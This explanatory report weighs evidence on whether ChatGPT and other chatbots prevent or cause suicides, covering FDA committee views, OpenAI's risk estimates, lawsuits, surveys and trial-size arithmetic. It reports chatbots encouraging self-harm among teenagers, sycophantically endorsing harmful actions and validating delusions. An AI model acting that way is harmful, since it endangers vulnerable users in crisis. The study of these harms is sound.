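Therabot's trial would have met only some of the committee's requirements. Members did not think a waiting list was an ideal control. They wanted participants who resembled real patients, and they asked developers to measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted developers to analyse adverse events and false negatives, where the chatbot fails to notice a danger. This would bring the evidence closer to what a net-benefit judgement needs.

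The committee became more cautious as the FDA's staff removed safeguards from their example. It would consider allowing the chatbot to be sold without a prescription only for mild depression and with strong evidence that it worked as well as a supervised version. Members saw much greater risk in a chatbot that diagnosed people by itself, because it would have to reliably rule out other illnesses and detect suicidal thoughts. They were very uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by people aged 21 or under. These views amount to a net-benefit standard that requires more evidence for at-risk users, much as the FDA's warning on antidepressants focused on young people.

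Jacobson urged the committee not to expect perfection and compared therapy chatbots with driverless cars, which are judged against human drivers. He also said developers should bear most of the responsibility when a chatbot directly causes harm. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, worried that a company might cite authorisation as a defence against claims by injured users.

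Several speakers worried about products that change after approval, as Tessa had. The FDA already lets makers set out planned updates in advance. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with chatbots that change constantly. Two speakers from MIT proposed requiring companies to let independent researchers test each chatbot continuously with simulated users in crisis. Such testing would catch some harmful changes without exposing anyone's private conversations.

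None of this would apply to most chatbots that people use for support. The meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots, and the FDA generally does not regulate low-risk wellness products. Slingshot places Ash in that category and tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Zuckerman called the distinction flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from mild distress to a crisis. The distinction also gives companies a reason to claim less for their products, because a company that says its chatbot treats depression must produce evidence that a company selling "wellness" does not need.

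## ChatGPT's at-risk users and the deaths expected among them

ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without a trial like Therabot's. Most of what outsiders know about its at-risk users comes from OpenAI, which can analyse their conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot.

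ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the groups would count them twice. The Daily Aus describes the 1.2 million as people who talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation, but OpenAI's category is narrower, and the number who mention suicidal thoughts without a plan is probably larger.

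ChatGPT had grown to 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, according to CTV News, and to 1.2 billion by that September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If the shares have not changed, about 1.8 million users a week now show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the shares may well have changed. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users changed. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use, which Chakarian covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

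### How OpenAI finds these users and whom it misses

OpenAI writes detailed guides to what distress looks like in a conversation, and its system flags conversations that seem to match. People can check only a small part of what it flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

Any such system makes two kinds of error, missing real cases and wrongly flagging other users, and when cases are rare, even small error rates can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. It would report a share of 0.235%, which is more than 50% too high. A system that caught only half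 of them and wrongly flagged no one would report 0.075%, which is 50% too low. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases, but it gives neither error rate. The true number could be well above or below 1.2 million.

False positives might include a novelist working on a scene or a parent worried about a child. The system misses anyone whose signs are only implicit, because the 0.15% figure covers explicit ones. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of risk can also be subtle, spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. Some users never mention suicide. Speaking of Suicide cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, that they were considering it. Freedenthal suspects that people tell chatbots more than they tell other people, but nobody has established this.

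A weekly figure also does not show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total must lie between 1.2 million, if the same people show these signs every week, and about 62 million, if the people are different each week.

### Altman's estimate

Altman roughly estimated the number of suicides among ChatGPT's users in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (Roytburg, 2025, *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched*). He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and supposed that 10% of those people used ChatGPT, so 1,500 people a week might have talked to it and then died by suicide. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, and he wondered whether ChatGPT could have said something better.

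His starting figure was slightly high. The World Health Organization's total of about 720,000 suicides a year is roughly 13,850 a week, and a tenth of that is 1,385.

Either figure counts only the overlap between two common things, using ChatGPT and dying by suicide. The same arithmetic would give 1,500 deaths a week among the users of a weather app if a tenth of the people who died had used it. The arithmetic does not show that any of the 1,500 ChatGPT users mentioned suicide to it, let alone that a reply affected what they did.

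Altman's 1,500 combines two of the four groups of users, those who would have died either way and those whose deaths ChatGPT caused. It leaves out everyone whose death ChatGPT prevented. So the estimate would be the same whether ChatGPT had caused none of these deaths or hundreds of them, and whether it had saved nobody or thousands.

### The deaths expected if ChatGPT had no effect

The same arithmetic is more useful as a baseline. About 720,000 suicides a year among roughly 8 billion people is a rate of 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, the expected number of deaths among 800 million users would be:

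800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year, or about 1,385 a week

This repeats Altman's estimate using the World Health Organization's total, since 800 million users are a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. With 1.2 billion users, the expected number of deaths rises to 108,000 a year, or about 2,080 a week.

With a baseline this large, even a small change in risk affects many lives. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its 800 million users' risk of suicide by 1%, the difference would be 720 deaths a year. A 0.1% change would make a difference of 72 deaths a year, or one for every 11 million users. No user, family or doctor could notice an effect that small from their own experience.

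The calculation assumes that each counted user is a different person, that the same people use ChatGPT all year, and that they would otherwise die by suicide at the world's average rate. The first assumption is doubtful. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that a 2025 study of ChatGPT's use, conducted partly by researchers affiliated with OpenAI, counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts would count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, but if a quarter of the 1.2 billion counted users were duplicates, the expected deaths would fall from 108,000 to 81,000.

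The third assumption matters more, because suicide rates differ greatly by age, sex and country. The table shows how the baseline would change if ChatGPT's users resembled different populations.

| If users died by suicide at the rate of | Rate per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year, 800 million users | Effect of a 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women worldwide | 6 | 48,000 | 480 |
| Everyone worldwide | 9 | 72,000 | 720 |
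| Everyone aged 13 and over | 11 | 90,000 | 900 |
| Men worldwide | 12 | 96,000 | 960 |
| Everyone in the United States | 15 | 120,000 | 1,200 |

The figures for men and women assume that men die by suicide at twice the rate of women, which is roughly true worldwide. Real users include both, so sex affects the baseline less than the table suggests. The baseline would be 76,800 if 60% of users were men and 67,200 if 40% were.

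The row for people aged 13 and over leaves out younger children, who make up about a fifth of the world's population, very rarely die by suicide, and are too young to use ChatGPT under OpenAI's terms. The figure for ChatGPT's users may be lower, because suicide rates in many countries are highest among old people, who probably use ChatGPT less. This would make little difference in the United States, where the rate among people aged 15 to 34 is also about 15 per 100,000.

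The American figure is based on almost 50,000 deaths in 2023. Even if every American used ChatGPT, most of its 800 million users would live elsewhere, so the true baseline is probably below 120,000. It could still be higher than a baseline calculated from the world average if people who are lonely, ill or in crisis are more likely to use ChatGPT than others of the same age, sex and country.

The top and bottom rows differ by 72,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the effect of a 1% change in risk at the world rate. So even if OpenAI learned of every suicide among its users, it could not find ChatGPT's effect by subtracting the expected number from the actual one. Chance would also hide the smallest effects. A yearly total that averages 72,000 would normally vary by about 530 in either direction, several times the 72 deaths that a 0.1% change in risk would add or prevent.

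The vast majority of the 1.2 million people would live through a given week even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so OpenAI cannot treat their survival as evidence that its product works. If 45% of the 1,385 users expected to die in a given week had shown explicit signs of planning to ChatGPT during that week, they would be about 620 of the 1.2 million, or one in 1,900.

### Deaths in lawsuits and news reports

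Public counts of deaths linked to chatbots are far smaller than the number of suicides expected among ChatGPT users. At the expected rate of 72,000 a year, about 197 users would die by suicide on an average day. Freedenthal counted 11 suicides linked to chatbots, including chatbots other than ChatGPT, in the almost three years from March 2023 to December 2025. OpenAI faced 50 or more lawsuits by September 2026, 30 of which concerned a school shooting. Even if each of the others concerned a separate suicide, the total would equal the deaths expected in a few hours.

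The most systematic press count is by Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*. They searched Google News for reports of people whose mental health had deteriorated after using a chatbot. The 71 articles they kept were published between September 2025 and January 2026 and covered 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clearly coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide. The abstract calls these 35 "cases", but several articles can describe the same death, so they probably cover fewer than 35 deaths.

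At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit, so the press count and the lawsuit count overlap heavily, and neither can be used to confirm the other. Chung and colleagues stress that their figures describe news coverage and cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they have no matching count of users.

#### Why these counts can be too low

Public counts may miss a death because nobody reads the person's conversations with ChatGPT. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Laura Reiley's daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If nobody had opened her chat history, her death would have looked unrelated to ChatGPT. Other families may not have the password or may find the conversations gone.

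Even families who find the conversations may not sue or talk to a reporter, and where they live affects whether they do. In Chung and colleagues' sample, 51 of the 71 articles (72%) described a case in the United States, which has about 7% of the world's suicides, and 10 described a case in Canada. The researchers searched only in English and French, which explains part of the imbalance. American lawsuits and newspapers probably explain much of the rest. Similar deaths in India or Brazil could easily go unreported or appear only in languages the researchers did not search.

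#### Why these counts can be too high

A user's conversation with ChatGPT shortly before dying is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused the death. The 1,385 expected deaths a week are among weekly users, so most of those people would have used ChatGPT within a few days of dying even if it had no effect. With so many users, some of those conversations will be about suicide.

News reports rarely help readers allow for this. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation, and in 38 the person's history of mental illness was unknown. Only one article drew mainly on police or medical records. Most of the others relied on chat logs, which can show what a chatbot wrote but not what the person would have done without it.

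Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, an opinion piece, argues that lawsuits and commentators assign blame with far more confidence than the science of suicide allows. Clinicians often fail to predict the deaths of patients they know well, so outsiders should hesitate to say that one influence was decisive. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat every publicised death as caused by a chatbot. But it makes chatbots' influence equally hard to rule out, so it is not evidence that they cause no deaths. Techdirt accepts that some replies could make a crisis worse.

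PolitiFact reports that OpenAI has responded to the Raine family's lawsuit partly by saying that Adam Raine showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT. Such a history makes it more likely that a person would have died without the chatbot, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed, because people already at risk may be the most easily influenced by a harmful reply. They may also be the most likely to benefit from a good one.

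#### Why they cannot show the net effect

Even a perfect count of the deaths that chatbots caused would leave out the deaths they prevented.

Suppose that ChatGPT causes 72 deaths a year and prevents 720, and that one in ten of the deaths it causes becomes public. About seven cases would reach the courts or the news each year, while ChatGPT would prevent 648 more deaths than it caused. Now suppose that it causes 720 deaths a year and prevents 72, but that only one in a hundred of the deaths it causes becomes public, because most families never read the conversations. The public would again hear of about seven cases a year, but ChatGPT would cause 648 more deaths than it prevented.

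## Evidence that general-purpose chatbots prevent or cause suicidal harm

Lawsuits and news reports examine chatbot use after someone has died, while researchers have mostly studied living people, either by asking users whether a chatbot helped or harmed them or by comparing the mental health of heavy and light users. These studies have not yet produced an estimate of chatbots' net effect on suicide. In August 2026, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues reported in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that no study had followed young users over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, whose human counsellors answer text messages from people in crisis.

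### Users who credit a chatbot with helping them

The strongest claim of benefit comes from students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, recruiting them by email from a list of its users (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Thirty wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One called it "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

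Preventing thirty suicide attempts would prevent far fewer than thirty deaths, because most people survive an attempt. At the American rate of about 15 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 1,006 would have an average of 0.15 deaths a year. Even if these students' risk was ten times as high, Replika could have prevented only one or two deaths a year among them.

The survey also excluded anyone who had quit Replika within a month, perhaps because it upset them. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* criticizes the study for glossing over years of reports from users who blamed Replika for mental health crises. Maples and colleagues recorded few such complaints, though one student felt dependent on the chatbot and two disliked its sexual conversations. The researchers acknowledge that selection bias may have made the results look better. Replika was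 also a different product in 2021, when it mixed generated replies with phrases psychologists had helped write and referred users who typed certain keywords to crisis lines.

Surveys that recruit from the general population avoid some of these problems. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. A year earlier, the share was 13.1% in a similar survey, reported in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025). In the later survey, 91.7% of those who had asked for advice found it helpful, although most of them chose "somewhat helpful" and only 25% chose "very helpful".

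These answers are weak evidence about suicide, because the question was about feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Approval is also a poor measure of whether advice helped. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. Users preferred the flattering replies and trusted them more.

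The survey is more informative about what young people might do without a chatbot. Of those who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice, a higher share than among other respondents. So for some users, the alternative to a chatbot includes a doctor. But about 70% of the advice-seekers in the sample had not talked to a physician about their mental health in that time, and 63% had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way.

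Leah Ajmani and colleagues surveyed American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them wanted as much help as possible from the chatbot, including referrals elsewhere, and worried less about possible harm. Several of that paper's authors have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot. The finding is good evidence of what people in crisis want, but that may not be what keeps them safe.

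### The people who cannot answer

These surveys are subject to survivorship bias because they exclude people who died. If a chatbot helped nine of every ten people in crisis and the tenth died because of it, all the survivors would report that it had helped them. A larger sample does not reduce this bias.

Lawsuits have the opposite bias from user surveys, because a wrongful-death suit requires a death. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't correct either bias. In the Replika survey, 30 of 1,006 students believed the chatbot helped them avoid a suicide attempt. The court filings concern deaths that families attribute to chatbots, among hundreds of millions of users. The two counts measure different outcomes in populations of very different sizes, so they can't be compared directly.

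Survivors' accounts make it plausible that chatbots prevent some deaths. Someone who was about to attempt suicide, opened a chatbot and then stopped has better evidence than an outsider about what changed their mind. But suicidal crises often pass anyway, so these accounts don't show how many deaths chatbots prevent.

### Teenagers who say a chatbot encouraged self-harm

In the most alarming survey, of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), reports these figures.

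It is unclear whether these percentages describe chatbot users or all the teenagers surveyed. *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, published by Florida Atlantic University, one of the universities that ran the survey, says in one place that nearly half of users had experienced at least one of 13 harms, and in another that nearly half of all the teenagers had. About 2,090 of the 3,466 teenagers had used a chatbot. If the 14.7% refers to users, about 307 teenagers reported encouragement to self-harm. If it refers to everyone surveyed, about 510 did, or nearly a quarter of users.

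Both numbers are surprisingly high, and the researchers had no transcripts to check them against. A teenager might count a clumsy reply, a dark role-play they started themselves, or a direct suggestion as harm. Some teenagers also exaggerate or joke in surveys, and even a small share of such answers can badly inflate the figure for a rare experience. Thirteen-year-olds reported more harm than older teenagers in several categories, and boys reported many harms more often than girls. Chatbots may respond worse to these groups, or these groups may use riskier chatbots or answer surveys less seriously.

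Even if nine in ten of these reports were mistaken, chatbots would still have broken the strict rule about behaviour in a great many conversations. The effect on deaths is much harder to infer, because the survey did not establish whether the teenagers who received such replies harmed themselves more than they otherwise would have, and it could not include any who had died.

### Distress as a reason to use a chatbot

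Comparing heavy users with other people avoids relying on users' opinions of the chatbot. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 adults in spring 2025, about a tenth of whom used AI at least daily. On a standard questionnaire, 32% of these daily users had at least moderate depression, compared with 26% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other background factors, the odds of at least moderate depression were 29% higher among daily users.

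Depression may lead people to use chatbots. Distress would then be a confounder, a factor that makes chatbot use and the outcome rise together by affecting both, even if neither causes the other.

An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide. One person in ten is in serious distress, with a suicide rate of 55 per 100,000 a year, and everyone else has a rate of 5. A fifth of the distressed people use a chatbot daily, compared with a tenth of the others. Of every 100,000 people, 11,000 would be daily users (2,000 of them in distress) and 89,000 would not (8,000 in distress). The suicide rates per 100,000 would be:

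Daily users: (2,000 × 55 + 9,000 × 5) ÷ 11,000 = 14.1

Everyone else: (8,000 × 55 + 81,000 × 5) ÷ 89,000 = 9.5

Daily users' suicide rate would be 48% higher than other people's, even though the chatbot had harmed nobody. If the chatbot instead prevented a fifth of the deaths among daily users, their rate would fall to 11.3. That is still 19% higher than everyone else's, so the chatbot would look dangerous even though it saved lives.

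Two details of the survey fit this explanation. Personal use was associated with more depression, while use for work or school was not. Harmful conversations could also be mostly personal, though, so this pattern does not rule out harm. People who used AI several times a day were slightly less depressed, on average, than those who used it once a day, which is odd if each conversation does damage. Perlis and colleagues write that their results fit depression leading to AI use just as well as AI use leading to depression. They also could not adjust for earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

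Research on Chinese students shows how easily such associations can mislead. In *Beyond Frequency* (2026), overall AI use had no association with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms, but the association was stronger for those who used it for programming. Programming with an AI seems unlikely to be worse for people than confiding in one, so the students who use it for each purpose probably differ in other ways.

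Following the same people over time can help establish whether distress or chatbot use came first. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This is better evidence than a one-time survey, and it suggests that much of the association comes from distress leading to use. But the researchers measured average symptoms, and a chatbot could badly harm a few people without changing the average.

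Less is known about who turns to a chatbot with suicidal thoughts. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for such thoughts. Participants were less likely to choose a chatbot than friends, family or professionals. Those with more severe anxiety were more inclined to use a chatbot, but no more inclined to use other sources of help. If that holds in larger samples, people who confide in chatbots differ from those who confide in therapists, so comparing the two groups' later outcomes would be misleading.

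### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Medical records have a major advantage over surveys because they remain available after a patient dies. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for mentions of chatbots or ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients.

For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, and suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

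The counts of 38 harmful and 32 constructive cases don't show the balance of harm and benefit, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a clinician is more likely to write down something worrying than a patient's remark that ChatGPT was good company. Only 0.2% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, which must be far below the share who used one. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" and says part of the rise in such notes probably comes from greater awareness among staff. The constructive cases may also be undercounted.

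The study also had no comparison group. Delusions and suicidal thoughts are common reasons for psychiatric care, and some of these patients would have got worse without a chatbot. Østergaard nevertheless advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots, partly because chatbots tend to validate users' beliefs. This precaution is reasonable for patients who have other care, since they give up little by following it.

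### A randomised trial of ChatGPT

Random assignment removes the bias caused by distress. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, whichever version they had.

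Participants in the trial chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, so the link between time spent and loneliness may exist because lonely people talked more. The trial supports causal conclusions only about the features the researchers randomly assigned, such as voice or text. Since everyone used a chatbot, the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

Like Therabot's trial, this trial was much too small and short to measure suicides. At the world's suicide rate, one would be expected in roughly 150 trials of this size.

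### Outages, releases and retired models

Researchers can sometimes learn about cause and effect when an outside event changes people's access to a product for reasons unrelated to their mental health. An outage does this to all of a chatbot's users at once. If suicides fell while ChatGPT was down, that would suggest that ChatGPT causes deaths, and a rise would suggest that ChatGPT prevents them.

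A ChatGPT outage would be a weak test of whether the chatbot affects suicide. If it had no effect, about 123 of its 1.2 billion weekly users would be expected to die by suicide in an average ten-hour period, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 11 in either direction. Researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it changed the total by about 25% or more, and they would need to know the hour of every death. Users might also switch to Claude or Gemini during the outage, and a few hours without ChatGPT would not undo the effects of months of earlier conversations.

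A new version of a chatbot can treat people in crisis differently. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared consecutive versions of five chatbots, using a simulated user who had suicidal thoughts and kept refusing outside help, in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. The newer version of each chatbot stopped recommending outside help sooner. Nobody knows whether this change prevents suicides by keeping people talking or causes them by keeping people away from other help.

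If a company released such a version in some countries several months before others, researchers could compare how suicide rates changed in the two groups of countries. They would have to rule out other causes, as they must for the fall in youth suicides after the launch of 988. A release that reached everyone within a few days would leave no comparison group.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o offers another possible comparison. Researchers could track the model's regular users before and after the retirement, alongside similar people who had used other models. But some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and losing it may be distressing in itself, so the result could differ from the effect of never having had it. If a million people had relied on GPT-4o and their suicide rate was 10 per 100,000 a year, about 100 would be expected to die by suicide in a year. A comparison of the year before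 with the year after could then reliably detect only a change of about 40% or more.

### How many people a trial would need

Companies could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot's safeguards. For example, half could get a version that keeps recommending outside help, and half a version that stops when the user declines. Such a trial would be ethical only if experts disagreed about which version was safer. It could help show whether a more careful design would save lives, but not whether having the chatbot is better than having none, because both groups would use it.

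The main obstacle is the size of the trial. Let p be the rate of the outcome in one group, and d the proportional change that researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, the number of people in each group is approximately:

n = 15.7 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × d²)

For a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year (p = 0.0001) and a 5% change (d = 0.05), this gives:

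n ≈ 15.7 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.0025) ≈ 63 million

If the two versions were equally safe, about 6,300 people would be expected to die in each group. A 5% change in deaths would be a difference of about 314, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 112. An effect has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference to be detected reliably, so a smaller trial could not reliably detect a 5% change.

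The two groups together would need 126 million people, or about a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users. At the world's suicide rate, an effect of this size (5%) would mean about 5,400 more or fewer deaths a year among 1.2 billion users.

Researchers can make the trial smaller by recruiting people at higher risk or by measuring something more common than death. In the table, the rates for high-risk users are invented. The rate of serious suicidal thoughts is the American figure in the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

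| Participants and outcome over a year | Rate | People per group, 5% change | People per group, 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, suicide | 10 per 100,000 | 63 million | 3.9 million |
| High-risk users, suicide | 500 per 100,000 | 1.25 million | 78,000 |
| All adults, serious suicidal thoughts | 5.2% | 114,000 | 7,200 |
| High-risk users, suicide attempt | 10% | 57,000 | 3,500 |

A trial that recruited only high-risk users could still cover a large share of suicides. If the overall suicide rate were 10 per 100,000 and 1% of users had a rate of 500, that 1% would account for half of all the deaths. But a chatbot might help people known to be at risk and harm others whom nobody was worried about. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports on the Human Line Project, which has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals linked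 to chatbots. Its founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. People submitted these accounts themselves, so the sample is biased, but a trial that recruited only people seeking support would probably miss many similar cases.

Measuring suicidal thoughts instead of deaths makes a trial far cheaper but its result harder to interpret. A chatbot that encouraged users to speak openly could increase reports of suicidal thoughts while reducing deaths, and one that taught users to keep quiet could do the opposite. Suicide attempts are a better substitute for deaths, though the two may not change equally.

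Any of these trials might need to be even larger because of how participants behave. If half the effect disappeared because people also used other chatbots, the trial would need four times as many participants, because n is inversely proportional to the square of d. This problem is worst when comparing having a chatbot with having none, the comparison that matters most to a net-benefit standard. Researchers cannot force people to use or avoid ChatGPT, but they could randomly offer some of them free access to a better version. If the offer led an extra 20% of people to use a chatbot, a 5% effect on those people would become a 1% difference between the groups. Detecting that difference would take about 1.6 billion people per group.

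### Linking conversations to health records

Whatever a study's design, researchers have to find out what happened to users after their conversations ended. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung, Østergaard and colleagues (2026) propose that clinicians report suspected cases of harm and that patients donate their conversations for research. With consent, researchers would link the conversations to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in the patients' health records. Morrin and colleagues also suggest recruiting some of these patients for supervised experiments that vary how much a chatbot flatters the user or how it ends a difficult conversation.

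Hopkins and colleagues want governments to require the kind of monitoring used for medicines, with public reports of harm. As with drugs, reports alone would not show how many people used the product safely. Linked records could supply that number if they included ordinary users as well as suspected cases. For suicide, the records would also have to include death registers.

The need for consent seriously limits this kind of study. If one in ten users agreed to link their account to a death register, OpenAI would have to ask about 1.26 billion people, slightly more than ChatGPT's weekly users, to get the 126 million it needed. Those who agreed might also be less distressed or less secretive than those who refused. Researchers would have to ask in advance, perhaps when people open an account, because they cannot ask someone who has died.

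A case-control study would need far fewer people. Researchers would compare the earlier chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar living people. If half of the living group used chatbots, about 1,900 deaths and 1,900 living people would be enough to detect a 20% difference in the odds of use. With access to the conversations, researchers could also check whether certain replies were more common before a death. Distress would remain a confounder, since people close to suicide may talk to chatbots more whether or not the chatbot affects them. Comparing each person's last week with their earlier weeks would control for lasting differences between people, but not for the worsening distress that often precedes a suicide.

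Zuromski and colleagues suggest a more detailed study of living teenagers, such as patients leaving a psychiatric ward. Participants would share their chatbot conversations and answer short surveys several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for help. Researchers could then see whether suicidal thoughts usually rose before or after a conversation. A rise beforehand would suggest that distress was driving the chatbot use. It would be more worrying if the thoughts rose afterwards, although this might also happen if teenagers opened the chatbot because they already felt a crisis coming.

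## How a chatbot should respond when a user mentions suicide

No study has yet shown which replies reduce suicides, but companies have to decide how their chatbots will respond. A chatbot can refuse to discuss suicide, refer the user to a hotline, alert another person or keep talking. It can also combine these, for example by giving a hotline number and continuing the conversation.

### Strict limits and what they cost

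The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity and has had suicidal thoughts herself, argues for strict limits in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). She says that in a crisis people's attention narrows to escaping their pain, and they may make permanent decisions they would not make days or even hours later. A chatbot should therefore never give them dangerous information or romanticise suicide. Whenever suicide comes up, it should say that it is a machine and direct the user towards other people, more firmly if the user becomes more distressed. Whiteside also wants chatbots to transfer users directly to the 988 crisis line, with AI companies helping to pay for the extra counsellors.

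Strict limits make the most sense for dangerous information. Someone with an innocent reason for asking loses little when the chatbot refuses, while someone in crisis may gain enough time for the crisis to pass. Fixed limits also protect users from their own instructions. Whiteside describes people sharing scripts for making a chatbot act as a therapist and never refer the user to anyone else.

Techdirt's opinion piece *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* argues that automatic hotline referrals can backfire. They can seem impersonal or judgmental, and a badly timed one can deepen a user's distress. Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to call the police. Alex Cardinell of Nomi, a companion chatbot, says most users turn to it when they have nobody else, and breaking character in a crisis could make them ignore its help. Cardinell has a commercial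 interest in this view, and nobody has tested it in a trial.

Both sides reject encouragement of suicide, and Whiteside doesn't want chatbots to go silent. They disagree mainly about whether every mention of suicide should lead to a referral. The health economist Ryan McBain takes a middle position in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*. His team asked 13 clinicians to rate how dangerous it would be to answer each of 30 questions about suicide. McBain suggests chatbots might answer adults' questions rated up to "high" and minors' questions rated only up to "medium", but never the most dangerous ones. He opposes cutting off someone who simply admits to suicidal thoughts, but thinks a series of increasingly worrying questions should trigger a stronger response than any one of them would alone.

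### When to intervene

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing when to intervene. Let p be the probability that a user is in danger, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of a miss. Intervening risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. Intervening is therefore better when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should intervene whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%.

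The threshold depends on the intervention. Suppose that missing a user at risk causes 1,000 units of harm. If showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it causes 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 0.1%. If wrongly alerting a relative causes 50 units, the threshold is 4.8%, and if an unnecessary police visit causes 500, it is 33%. The rule also assumes that the intervention works. If a hotline number prevented the harm for only one in ten of the people who needed it, failing to show it would cause 100 units of harm on average instead of 1,000, and the threshold would rise to about 1%.

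McBain's idea about a series of questions fits this rule. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk and that each of three questions is ten times as common among them as among other users. If the questions are independent signals, the probability that a user is at risk rises to 1.5% after the first question, 13% after the second and 60% after the third. The chatbot could show a hotline number after the first question and reserve more intrusive steps for the third.

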